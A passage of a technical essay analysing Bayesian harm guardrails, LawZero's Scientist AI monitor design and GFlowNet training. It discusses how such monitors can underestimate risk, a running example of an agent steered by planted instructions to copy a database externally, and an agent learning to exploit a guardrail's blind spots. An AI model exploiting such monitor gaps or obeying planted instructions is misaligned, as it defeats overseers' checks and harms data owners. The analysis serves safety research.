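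Suppose heads stands for harm and $p$ is 0.6. A surplus of 10 heads or tails gives one hypothesis more than 98 percent of the posterior, and after 10,000 tosses the chance of a surplus at least that large is more than 90 percent. The average rule therefore usually gives a score near 0.6 or 0.4, when the true risk is 0.5. The plausible-set rule can also underestimate the risk. Even at $\alpha = 10^{-8}$, a surplus of 46 tails removes the higher-risk hypothesis from the set. The score is then 0.4, which is below the true risk, so the bound fails. After 10,000 tosses, the chance of a surplus of at least 46 tails is about one in three.

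In the coin example, the posterior fails to converge because the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. When a single hypothesis is closest, as measured by KL divergence, the posterior concentrates on it under standard conditions, as *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains. That can be worse, because KL divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts all the data, and the one that predicts best overall can still understate harm. If the fair coin's hypotheses predict 40 and 65 percent heads, the first is closer. After 5,000 tosses, the posterior probability of the second, more cautious hypothesis will almost certainly be below one in a hundred million, and a guardrail with $\alpha = 10^{-8}$ will keep giving 0.4 when the true probability is 0.5.

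More data generally does not remove the effect of a false model class, although it does reduce the influence of a bad prior (Jewson, 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*). The posterior still narrows around the closest member of the class, but its width no longer matches the real uncertainty, so a 95 percent interval may contain the target less than 95 percent of the time. Even ordinary models can fail. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted simple linear regressions that assumed constant noise to data whose noise varied, and the posterior moved to ever more complicated models as the sample grew.

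They weaken the evidence by raising the likelihood to a power $w$ below 1, so that $P(H \mid D) \propto P(H)\,P(D \mid H)^w$. For a guardrail, this keeps low-probability hypotheses in the plausible set for longer. In the 60-40 coin example with $w = 0.1$, removing the alarming hypothesis takes a surplus of about 454 tails, which practically never happens within 10,000 tosses. After a million tosses, though, the chance of such a surplus is again about one in three. A fixed $w$ therefore only delays the removal, and Jewson notes that a single value cannot in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter at once.

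*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes a different kind of posterior, designed to make the mixture of hypotheses predict well as a whole and to keep a meaningful spread even when the model class is badly wrong. In the coin example, an equal mixture of the 60 percent and 40 percent hypotheses predicts the true frequency of 50 percent exactly, although both hypotheses are false. This approach would help the average rule most. The proofs for the plausible set concern the ordinary posterior and do not automatically apply to this one.

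An operator could instead enlarge the class until it is hard to believe that the truth lies outside it. Cohen and Hutter point to a countable class of computable models so broad that assuming it contains the truth is innocuous, but there is no practical way to compute the posterior over that class. A broader class also spreads the prior over more hypotheses, which lowers the prior of the true one and therefore the largest $\alpha$ that the theorem allows. The plausible set then includes more hypotheses that predict disaster, so the guardrail blocks more harmless actions.

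## The Scientist AI design, which samples explanations inside the guardrail

The blocking rules above assume that a posterior is available. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is trying to build a network that approximates one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed the design, called Scientist AI, in February 2025. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, describes the most detailed version so far. That version has a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, and an Explainer, which suggests unobserved statements that bear on the question. Ordinary program code, the Scaffold, runs both and controls what is released.

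### Claims and facts in the training data

Before training, a process called contextualization rewrites most text in the data as records that a certain person or system said something at a certain time and place. Only direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven statements enter the data as plain facts. If an agent writes "this is a routine backup", the data records that the agent wrote this, and the truth of the claim becomes a latent statement for the Predictor to judge. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, whereas a model trained on contextualized data should learn more about the people who make it.

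Whenever a query involves such a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among its latent statements. In the database case, the statements must therefore cover whether the copy really is a routine backup, but no rule requires them to cover the possibility of theft. The paper gives requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm.

### One query, answered in two ways

Suppose the Scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of harm if the database copy goes ahead. The Predictor can estimate this in a single pass through the network. Bengio and colleagues compare this direct estimate to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive. They warn that such estimates may be incoherent and may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

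The slower answer starts with the Explainer, which might propose the statements "the copy is a routine backup" and "an attacker planted the instructions", to be considered in that order. The Predictor gives the first a probability of 0.90. If the copy isn't a backup, it gives the second a probability of 0.20. It also estimates the probability of harm in each case: 0.01 for a backup, 0.95 for planted instructions, and 0.05 if neither statement is true, which leaves the software test. The system draws truth values at these rates and averages the resulting harm probabilities. With many draws, the average approaches

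$$0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.10 \times (0.20 \times 0.95 + 0.80 \times 0.05) = 0.032$$

The Explainer can also propose several sets of statements for the same query. If $s_k$ is the $k$-th set and $z_k$ the truth values drawn for it, the answer from $K$ draws is

$$\hat Q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(y \mid x, z_k), \qquad z_k \sim Q(\,\cdot \mid x, s_k)$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor, $x$ the context and $y$ the statement in question.

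The Explainer chooses which statements to consider, and the Predictor assigns their probabilities. With a sampler that generates whole explanations instead, any error in how often an explanation appears is also an error in its weight. If the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, every choice of statements would give the same average, equal to the direct estimate. The Explainer is useful because the Predictor is imperfect and may be more accurate on several small questions than on one large one. The paper's analogy is a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a guess from the axioms alone. The system can also show the statements to a person who wants to check the reasoning.

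With only two statements, the system could work through every combination of truth values and weight each by its probability, so that it wouldn't miss theft by chance. This soon becomes impractical, because 20 statements allow about a million combinations.

### When the guardrail withholds an answer

Before releasing an answer $q$, the Scaffold asks the Predictor for the probability of a harmful event $H$ if it releases $q$ and if it abstains. It withholds the answer if

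$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{abstain}) \;\ge\; \alpha$$

Here $c$ is the context, $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds, and $\alpha$ is a threshold the operator chooses, unrelated to the $\alpha$ of the plausible set. In both probabilities, the release is an intervention, so the Predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answer.

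LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the rule with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would and a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure leads to harm, so the Scaffold returns "noprediction". The example gives no figure for the risk of abstaining, so the first row below assumes 5 percent. The other two rows are invented for comparison.

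| Harm probability if the system abstains | Harm probability if it releases | Rise in log-odds | Decision at $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 2.10 | Withhold |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 | Release |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 2.30 | Withhold |

The rule lets an answer multiply the odds of harm by at most a fixed factor, about 2.7 at $\alpha = 1$. It therefore releases an answer that adds 20 percentage points to an already high risk, and withholds one that adds nine in a million to a tiny risk. An operator who weighs harms against blocked answers would usually want the opposite. Clipping very small and very large probabilities before taking log-odds, as the paper does, could change the result for the tiny risk but not for the high one.

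The rule also uses only one averaged probability for each option. Unlike the plausible-set rule in the 2025 work on harm bounds, it ignores how much the explanations disagree, even if the Explainer has found an alarming one. Bengio and colleagues argue that an alarming explanation raises the estimate by itself, but it does so only in proportion to its probability.

Small increases can also add up. If ten answers each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.9 and the effects accumulate, the odds grow about 8,000-fold, and a risk of one in 100,000 becomes about 7.5 percent. The paper therefore sets a separate limit for the whole deployment, but states that someone still has to check or assume that the rule for single answers keeps the total below it.

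### Epistemic caution

A guardrail does the most damage when it is confident that a dangerous action is safe. Bengio and colleagues define *epistemic caution* to describe the absence of this kind of error. At a level $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the Predictor fails on a query if

$$Q(y \mid x) < \tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ while } \ P_n(y \mid x) > \rho$$

where $P_n$ is the exact posterior given $n$ observations. It also fails in the mirror-image case, where $Q$ is above $1 - \rho/2$ and $P_n$ is below $1 - \rho$. For example, at $\rho = 0.1$, a harm estimate of 0.03 is a failure if the posterior probability is 0.20. A Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every $\rho$, the share of queries on which it fails approaches zero as training continues.

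Under this definition, an error that matters to a guardrail may count as a failure only for a narrow range of $\rho$, or not at all. Suppose the Predictor scores the database copy at 0.014 when the posterior probability is 0.032. This is a failure only for $\rho$ between 0.028 and 0.032, so an auditor who tests at 0.1 or 0.01 will not find it. A score of 0.017 would not be a failure at any $\rho$, because the posterior probability is less than twice the score. Yet an operator whose break-even point is 0.02 would wrongly allow the copy in both cases.

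The failure rate also depends on how common each kind of query is. If one query in 100,000 is an attack, and the Predictor fails on every attack and on nothing else, its failure rate is only 0.001 percent. Bengio and colleagues accept that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare queries, and they exclude adversarial queries from their guarantee.

### What the accuracy argument assumes

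The proof of epistemic caution is short because it assumes the hard part, which is that training works. Under Assumption 4.13, as training continues, the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the queries it receives in use. A failure at level $\rho$ requires a gap of more than $\rho/2$ between the answer and the posterior, so if large gaps become rare, failures do too. The proof is valid, but its assumption would be false if the network never learned to take theft into account and such cases kept occurring.

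The assumption also doesn't tell an operator how close the Predictor is to the posterior at any given time. The paper leaves measuring this computational uncertainty to future work and suggests using a safety margin in the meantime. If errors are at most $\delta$, an answer below the threshold minus $\delta$ implies that the posterior is below the threshold. For the database copy, an operator who believed that errors were at most 0.005 would accept a score of 0.014 against a threshold of 0.02, but the actual error is 0.018, so the posterior is 0.032, which is above the threshold.

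One proposal is to ask the Predictor about the posterior, for instance whether the posterior probability of harm is below 0.02. The data and the prior determine the answer, so a predicted probability of 0.6 would suggest that the network hasn't finished computing it. But the same network answers this question, so if it has failed to learn about theft, it may be wrongly confident here too.

Appendix C.2 addresses the objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable and data are finite. It states that the accuracy guarantees hold only in the limit of enough data and computation, that averaging with the Explainer reduces error, and that operators should use conservative thresholds and abstain when uncertainty is large. This advice is sensible when the system recognizes its uncertainty. But a missing explanation can make the system look more certain, as leaving out theft did in the database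 case, so the omission may not trigger abstention.

Even if training converged perfectly, the Predictor would only match the posterior, and the paper acknowledges that the data may not contain enough information for the posterior to recognize a hazard. The design also assumes that latent statements keep their ordinary meaning although nobody labels them as true or false. When an audience member asked which part of the program might prove hardest, Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, said he could not completely rule out that this meaning would drift. He proposed tests that compare how the Predictor and an ordinary language model use the statements.

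### If the Explainer never proposes theft

Suppose the Explainer generates only the required question, whether the copy is a routine backup. The Predictor must then estimate in one step how harmful the copy is if it isn't a backup.

| Statements proposed | What the Predictor takes into account | Harm probability if not a backup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, planted instructions | Tests and theft | 0.23 | 0.032 |
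| Backup only | Tests and theft | 0.23 | 0.032 |
| Backup only | Tests only | 0.05 | 0.014 |

The omission changes the result only if the Predictor also overlooks theft. But the two errors are likely to occur together, because the Predictor learns about unobserved statements from the ones the Explainer proposes in training. If the Explainer never proposed planted instructions, the Predictor would get little practice in judging them.

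The lower average can change the decision. Suppose the guardrail applies the log-odds rule to the agent's action, and the probability of harm if the guardrail blocks the copy is 0.001. An estimate of 0.032 raises the log-odds by 3.5, and an estimate of 0.014 raises them by about 2.65. At $\alpha = 3$, the guardrail blocks the copy in the first case and allows it in the second.

The direct estimate could catch the omission if the training data recorded the outcomes of many similar copies, because the network could learn the overall rate of harm without representing theft. A direct estimate of 0.032 beside an average of 0.014 would be a useful warning. The paper does not require the Scaffold to compare the two estimates, and it uses the same symbol for both. The comparison would help least with a new kind of attack, where there are no outcomes to learn from and explanations are most needed.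 Agreement between the estimates would also be weak evidence, because they come from the same network and the training objective is supposed to penalize inconsistent answers.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the part that generates explanations need not be as trustworthy as the part that judges them, and compare the two to an untrusted prover and a reliable verifier. The comparison works for false explanations, which the Predictor can give a low probability, but less well for omissions, because the Predictor cannot assess an explanation it never receives. In a proof system, the verifier rejects a claim if the prover leaves out a necessary step, whereas a guardrail that needs an explanation of *harm* before it blocks will allow an action if the argument has a gap. Requiring a convincing explanation of why an action is *safe* would match the analogy, but would block more harmless actions.

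The paper's safety guarantee probably doesn't cover a single omission, such as failing to think of theft in one case, because it excludes "honest but uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute". The main theorem concerns *dangerous* Predictors, whose deployment behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm above the overall limit. Under the theorem, the chance that training produces one is at most the largest share of such Predictors among untrained networks with similar loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share.

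By contrast, if the Explainer misses planted instructions in every case, the guardrail makes the same error thousands of times, always in the direction of allowing harm. Such a system could qualify as a dangerous Predictor, because the definition depends on the resulting risk and not on intent. But the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare is weaker here. Bengio and colleagues consider a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to make 10,000 separate errors to cause a certain harm. If 1 percent of Predictors make each error, and the errors are independent, the share that make them all is $10^{-20{,}000}$. If one missing explanation causes all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem does not assume independence, but it doesn't provide a number to replace the one in the example. Training may also fail to correct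 the omission, because leaving out an explanation that matters in only a few training cases adds little to the loss. The paper requires training to give enough weight to safety questions, but this would help only if those questions included cases where the missing explanation affects the answer.

### Objections about cost and competition

In an interview with Bengio on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin objected that using a Scientist AI to monitor an equally capable agent would roughly double the computing cost, because a developer would have to train two models. Bengio said this was roughly right, but he expected a guardrail to need less computation than a general agent because it specializes in predicting harm. He expected training the Scientist AI to cost about as much as training an ordinary model, since only the data format and the objective would change.

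The smaller guardrail is hard to reconcile with another of Bengio's arguments, that an agent may find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself. The estimate also leaves out the compute needed to answer queries. If the Explainer proposes 20 sets of five statements, the Predictor has to evaluate 100 statements and then make 40 harm estimates, 20 for releasing and 20 for abstaining. The direct method needs two passes. A guardrail that checks every action of an agent might have to use the slower method only for doubtful cases and rely on the direct estimate to identify them.

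Wiblin also asked whether an agent could learn to defeat the guardrail. Bengio called the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because no guardrail will ever be perfect. His solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit questions on which the guardrail is unreliable. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an excerpt from a promotional book, LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first to monitor other companies' systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. LawZero can't train those systems together with its guardrail.

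Another longstanding worry is that a system that only predicts will be less capable than one that acts and learns from the results. Bengio replied that a good predictor can estimate which experiment would be most informative, and that it can learn practical skills from records of what other agents did. Wiblin also said many safety researchers think their limited time should go to patching current systems, because cutting the risk of disaster from 50 percent to 10 percent would be worth four times as much as cutting it from 10 percent to zero. Bengio answered that the two efforts are compatible, and that his would cost a fraction of what companies now spend.

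### Experiments and the missing training loss

LawZero's research page does not list any experiment with a Predictor or an Explainer. The one experimental paper there found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect, often with perfect accuracy, that researchers had masked their internal activations or added noise to them. It did not test whether an Explainer finds the plausible explanations. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work on Scientist AI as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

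Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch, and also fine-tune existing ones. The safety guarantee requires training from scratch, so evidence that the fine-tuned models are safe would have to come from tests. Both kinds of experiment are meant to show that the method reduces deception, and LawZero hopes they will also show no loss of capability. Neither result would show how often the Explainer misses a plausible explanation. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. Bengio expected the total to reach hundreds of millions soon, which he considered enough for a proof of concept, though tiny compared with the leading companies' budgets.

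The training objective is also undecided. The July 2026 paper requires it to be zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior on every query, and never to reward a Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. The paper does not name a loss that meets these conditions for either the Predictor or the Explainer. Such a loss has to train a network to approximate a posterior that nobody can compute directly. For an early implementation, the paper cites the GFlowNet that Tristan Deleu and colleagues built in 2022 to sample causal graphs.

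## Training a GFlowNet to sample explanations

A GFlowNet can learn to sample from a posterior that nobody can compute, because its training requires no samples from that posterior, only a *score*, a positive number that a program can compute for any complete explanation. The natural choice of score is the explanation's prior probability times the probability of the evidence given that explanation, which is proportional to the posterior. Computing the posterior itself would require dividing by the total score of all possible explanations, and even if each explanation is only a short paragraph, there are more possible wordings than a computer could list.

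### Building an explanation in steps

Each partly built explanation is a *state*, and construction starts with an empty state and ends with a complete explanation. The *forward policy* $P_F(s' \mid s)$ is the network's probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. In the basic theory that Jain and colleagues present, every step adds something, so a path never returns to an earlier state.

Suppose the guardrail explains the database copy by first choosing who ordered it and then its purpose. The scores are 0.90 for a backup, 0.08 for a software test and 0.02 for theft. They add up to 1 to keep the example simple, but real scores would be tiny and their total unknown. The correct policy chooses "the company" with probability 0.98 and "an attacker" with probability 0.02. After "the company", it chooses a backup with probability $0.90/0.98$, or 0.918, and a test with probability 0.082.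 The probability of reaching the backup is therefore $0.98 \times 0.918 = 0.90$, which matches its score. The "flow" in the method's name refers to picturing these probabilities as a flow, with 0.98 units passing through "the company" and then dividing into 0.90 for the backup and 0.08 for the test.

The network can often build the same explanation in more than one way. If the theft explanation consists of two statements, that an attacker planted the instructions and that the attacker owns the outside server, the network can add them in either order. Ten statements can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so summing the probabilities of all the paths to one explanation soon becomes impractical. The *backward policy* $P_B(s \mid s')$ avoids this sum by giving a probability, for each state $s'$, to every state that could have come just before it. These probabilities divide an explanation's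 score among the paths that lead to it. Text written from left to right doesn't need this division, because each partial text has only one possible predecessor.

### Trajectory balance

Let $\tau = (s_0 \to s_1 \to \dots \to s_n = z)$ be a path from the empty state $s_0$ to the explanation $z$, and let $R(z)$ be the score of $z$. The network also learns a number $Z$, the *normalizer*. Training aims to make the following equation true on every path:

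$$Z \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_F(s_i \mid s_{i-1}) \;=\; R(z) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_B(s_{i-1} \mid s_i)$$

The left side is the flow that the policy sends along the path, and the right side is the part of the explanation's score that belongs to the path. Now add up both sides over all paths that end at $z$. On the left, the path probabilities add up to $q(z)$, the total probability that the policy produces $z$. On the right, the backward products add up to 1, because anyone who walks back from $z$ must reach the empty state by one path or another. This leaves

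$$Z\, q(z) = R(z)$$

Summing over all explanations gives $Z = \sum_z R(z)$, since the probabilities $q(z)$ sum to 1. So $q(z) = R(z)/\sum_{z'} R(z')$, which is the posterior.

The choice of backward policy doesn't affect this result. If it divides the theft score evenly between the two orders, the forward policy must take each path with probability 0.01, so theft gets 0.02 in total. A 70 to 30 split changes the path probabilities to 0.014 and 0.006 but leaves the total the same.

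The trajectory balance loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides:

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau) = \left( \log \frac{Z \prod_i P_F(s_i \mid s_{i-1})}{R(z) \prod_i P_B(s_{i-1} \mid s_i)} \right)^2$$

Because the loss uses a logarithm, a tenfold error adds the same amount to it whether the explanation is likely or unlikely. This suits a guardrail, which has to estimate small probabilities of theft accurately, but training can correct the probability of the theft path only if it includes that path.

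Earlier GFlowNet losses compared neighboring states, so when training discovered a high-scoring object, the first decisions were slow to change. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced the loss above, which adjusts every decision on a path at once. This makes the training signal noisier, because a single number is used to correct a long series of choices. According to *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023), the loss has a single global minimum for any fixed backward policy, and the policy at that minimum samples from the target distribution.

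A guardrail is given a new case $x$ each time, so its policy and normalizer must take $x$ as an input. This conditioning makes the method amortized. Hu, Malkin and colleagues (2023) trained conditional GFlowNets in *GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models*, for instance to sample the grammatical structure of a given sentence.

### Zero loss without the theft explanation

The proof requires the loss to be zero on every path, but training only measures it on the paths the policy samples. If the policy never samples theft, it can set its normalizer to 0.98 and assign probabilities of 0.918 to the backup and 0.082 to the test. The loss is then zero on every path it samples. On the backup path, for example, $0.98 \times 0.918 = 0.90$, as the equation requires.

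Neural networks rarely give an option a probability of exactly zero, so the table uses one in a million.

| Explanation | Score | Correct policy | Policy that misses theft | Loss under the policy that misses theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine backup | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.918 | about 0 |
| Software test | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.082 | about 0 |
| Theft | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.000001 | about 98 |
| Normalizer | | 1.00 | 0.98 | |

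The loss on the theft path is very large, but the policy takes that path only once in a million tries. The average loss over the policy's own samples is therefore about 0.0001, and a developer watching the training curve would conclude that the network had finished learning. The guardrail would still estimate the risk of the copy at 0.013 instead of 0.032.

Nobody can detect the error from the normalizer either, because it is 2 percent too low but the true total is unknown. Comparing runs can help a little. If two policies both have zero loss on their own samples, the one with the larger normalizer has found explanations with a higher total score. But if both runs miss the same explanation, comparing their normalizers won't reveal the omission.

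### Training on paths the policy would rarely take

The correct policy has zero loss on every path, so the training paths can come from any source that gives every path some chance of being sampled, not just from the current policy. Jain and colleagues note that a large enough network, trained for long enough on such a source, converges to the right probabilities. This *off-policy* training is the main reason to hope that a GFlowNet will find explanations that other samplers miss.

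One source is a *tempered* copy of the policy, which flattens the probabilities by raising each to a power below 1 and rescaling. With a power of one half, the one-in-a-million chance of choosing "an attacker" becomes about one in a thousand, and training soon samples the theft path. But if a long explanation starts with a probability of $10^{-30}$, the same flattening only raises it to about $10^{-15}$, so no training run will sample it, even though every path still has some chance.

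Tempering also wastes computation on nonsense. Suppose each explanation has 100 words and the policy picks an unsuitable word 1 percent of the time. About 37 percent of its explanations then contain no unsuitable words. Tempering with a power of one half raises the rate of unsuitable words to about 9 percent, so fewer than one explanation in 10,000 contains none, and the system still has to generate and score all the others.

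A *replay buffer* stores earlier explanations and their scores so that training can return to them. This saves scoring them again and stops the network from forgetting rare explanations. The buffer cannot supply an explanation that no run has found, and old samples can make training less effective. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) varied how often training used the most recent samples while a small language model learned to summarize posts. When training used them for 40 percent of queries, a stronger model preferred the resulting summaries 67 percent of the time. This rose to 82 percent when training used them for 50 percent of queries, and was 80 percent when it used them for 60 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues also warn that a buffer that favors high scores can make the policy collapse onto a few modes. To reduce noise in the trajectory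 balance signal, they used about 20 responses per query, while comparable methods use 4.

Developers can also start from an explanation they already know. They take it apart with the backward policy and train on the resulting path, even if the forward policy would rarely produce it. If half the training examples showed theft, ordinary imitation would make the network sample theft too often. Trajectory balance avoids this because its loss is zero only when the network samples theft with probability 0.02, however often the path appears in training. This assumes the network can fit every path. A smaller network will make errors, and the choice of training paths determines where.

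Jain and colleagues give another reason to expect good coverage. A sampler that moves by small random steps learns nothing from the modes it has visited, whereas a network may generalize from them. If three known modes lie at three corners of a square, the network may predict a fourth at the remaining corner. For a guardrail, this could mean that a network that has learned about theft through instructions planted in emails will also propose instructions planted in calendar invitations. The argument gives less reason to expect the network to propose an attack unlike any it has encountered.

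### Causal graphs small enough to check

The most direct way to test a GFlowNet is on a problem small enough that we can calculate the exact posterior, such as inferring a causal graph over a few variables. Each variable is a node, an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B, and no chain of arrows may lead back to its start. The GFlowNet starts with no arrows and adds one at a time. A finished graph's score is its prior probability times the probability of the data given that graph.

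Passive observation often cannot determine the direction of an arrow in a causal graph. Jain and colleagues give the example of two correlated variables, where "A causes B" and "B causes A" may fit any amount of observational data equally well but predict different results if someone changes A. A method that returns one graph has to pick arbitrarily, while a sampler that matches the posterior returns both, each about half the time if the prior treats them alike, so averaging over its samples shows that the direction is uncertain.

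Tristan Deleu and colleagues introduced this use of GFlowNets in 2022 and tested it on graphs with five variables. There are only 29,281 such graphs, so they could score every one, and the sampler's probabilities for individual arrows came close to the exact values. In 2023 they extended the method so that one GFlowNet samples both the graph and the strength of each causal effect, and again compared it with exact answers on small graphs. These results are good evidence that training can reach the posterior when the score is explicit and the space is small, but weaker evidence about missed modes, because a training run can visit most of 29,281 graphs. With ten variables there are about $4 \times 10^{18}$ graphs, too many to check the sampler against a complete list.

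### Reasoning chains in a language model

Written explanations make up a far larger space than causal graphs. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, treated a language model's chain of reasoning as a latent explanation $z$ that connects a question $x$ to an answer $y$. The chains they wanted to sample follow the posterior

$$p(z \mid x, y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{LM}}(z, y \mid x)$$

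where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the probability that a pretrained language model gives to a text. The model can easily score a chain followed by an answer. It cannot easily sample chains that fit a given answer, because it writes from left to right and the answer comes last. So they took a copy of the model, fine-tuned it with LoRA, and trained it as a GFlowNet with the original model's joint probability as the score. The loss was a relative of trajectory balance that compares every pair of points along a chain. Training paths came from the policy itself, a tempered copy and a replay buffer.

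For a question whose answer is unknown, the sampler sees only $x$, and the prediction averages over its chains:

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_z q(z \mid x)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x, z)$$

A guardrail could use the method to sample explanations of logs it has already seen, with the logs as $y$, or to sample lines of reasoning about an action whose outcome is still unknown.

In the simplest experiment, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had to produce random whole numbers from 0 to 100 with equal probability, so the correct distribution was known. Before training, the model's KL divergence from the uniform distribution was 3.37, and GFlowNet training reduced it to about 0.0001. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that maximizes reward, taught the model to produce valid numbers but left the distribution badly skewed, because every valid number earned the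 same reward.

Two further tasks tested writing. In one, GPT-2 XL had to continue a short prompt with a likely sentence. Given eight samples per prompt, the GFlowNet found likelier and more varied sentences than the best standard search method. With five times the computation, the search method caught up on likelihood but not on variety. In the other task, a smaller GPT-2 model filled in the fourth sentence of a five-sentence story, after training on 900 stories. On 100 new stories, GPT-4 rated the GFlowNet's sentences 3.4 on average, against 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning and 2.4 for plain prompting. On a standard measure of similarity to the original sentence, the three methods scored 0.184, 0.094 and 0.081 respectively.

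The remaining tasks used GPT-J for prediction. In the first, the model classified sentences from film reviews as subjective or objective, given 10, 20 or 50 labeled examples. The GFlowNet generated ten reasons for each sentence, and the prediction was the majority vote of the resulting answers. In the arithmetic task, the model added and subtracted with a calculator that could only handle two numbers at a time. Training used 1,000 problems with answers and 50 with worked steps, all with three or four numbers. Problems with five numbers tested whether the skill carried over to longer problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

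| Method | Reviews, 10 labels | Reviews, 20 labels | Reviews, 50 labels | Sums of 3 numbers | Sums of 4 numbers | Sums of 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt (20 for sums) | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | | | | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
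| GFlowNet, then supervised | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 | | | |

The paper's introduction reports a gain of 10.9 points over supervised fine-tuning on reviews with 10 labels, but that figure is for the last row, which includes a supervised stage. The GFlowNet alone gained 7.1 points. With 50 labels, supervised fine-tuning alone did slightly better than the GFlowNet alone. The gains on arithmetic are much larger. On that task, PPO found sequences that scored well but did not call the calculator correctly.

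These results, on models that were small and old even for 2023, show that sampling many chains can improve predictions when labels are scarce. Except in the random-number task, they do not show that each chain appears as often as the posterior requires. A majority vote also discards the information that would be most useful to a guardrail, since votes of six to four and ten to zero give the same answer. Hu and colleagues mention estimating epistemic uncertainty only as a possible future use.

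### Errors in the score

A perfect sampler reproduces whatever mistakes its score contains. If the language model scores theft at 0.001 instead of 0.02, a GFlowNet with zero loss on every path will almost never sample theft. More training will only bring its samples closer to the wrong score. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, so it does not fix hallucination or poor calibration.

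The joint probability of a text also depends on its wording, not only on how plausible its content is. If one account of the theft is ten words longer than another, and the model gives each extra word a probability of one half, the longer account scores about a thousandth as much, even though the attack itself is no less likely. The total weight of theft therefore depends on how many natural phrasings it has and how long they are, which is a poor basis for a safety decision. The statement-by-statement design of Scientist AI avoids part of this problem, because a separate network estimates whether each statement is true.

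Another option is to replace the likelihood with a more useful score. In *GFLOWPO*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a GFlowNet to find good prompts for a language model. Their target was initially a posterior over prompts, but the likelihood of the training answers predicted accuracy on new questions poorly. They replaced it with the number of correct training answers, still multiplied by the prompt's prior probability. The resulting prompts averaged 78.7 percent accuracy on six text classification tasks, compared with 76.0 percent for the best alternative.

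With the new score, though, the spread of the samples doesn't measure the uncertainty that more data would remove. A prompt that yields correct answers to 80 percent of the questions gets twice the weight of an equally natural one that yields 40 percent, whether there are ten questions or a thousand. The distribution therefore never narrows as evidence accumulates. Under a proper likelihood it would, because each new question would multiply the ratio between the two weights.

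### Post-training of language models since 2025

Recent work has mostly used GFlowNet losses to make language models better at mathematics and programming. This is *post-training*, the stage in which developers refine a pretrained model, often by rewarding good answers. The usual target gives an answer $y$ to a question $x$ the score

$$R(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

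where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. This has the form of a posterior, with the original model as the prior. But $e^{\beta r}$ is a preference that the developer chooses, so the spread of answers need not reflect doubt about which answer is true.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, compared this approach with PPO and with GRPO, which rewards an answer for doing better than other answers to the same question. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with FlowRL averaged 48.4 percent, against 43.3 for PPO and 38.3 for GRPO. GPT-4o-mini rated its solutions nearly twice as diverse as PPO's. FlowRL's loss is a modified form of trajectory balance. Zhu and colleagues show that the unmodified loss has the same expected gradient as reverse KL, so it too penalizes missed modes only lightly.

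One of the changes matters for anyone who wants to read the samples as probabilities. To stop long answers from destabilizing training, FlowRL divides the log-probabilities by the answer's length $|y|$. Setting the modified loss to zero gives

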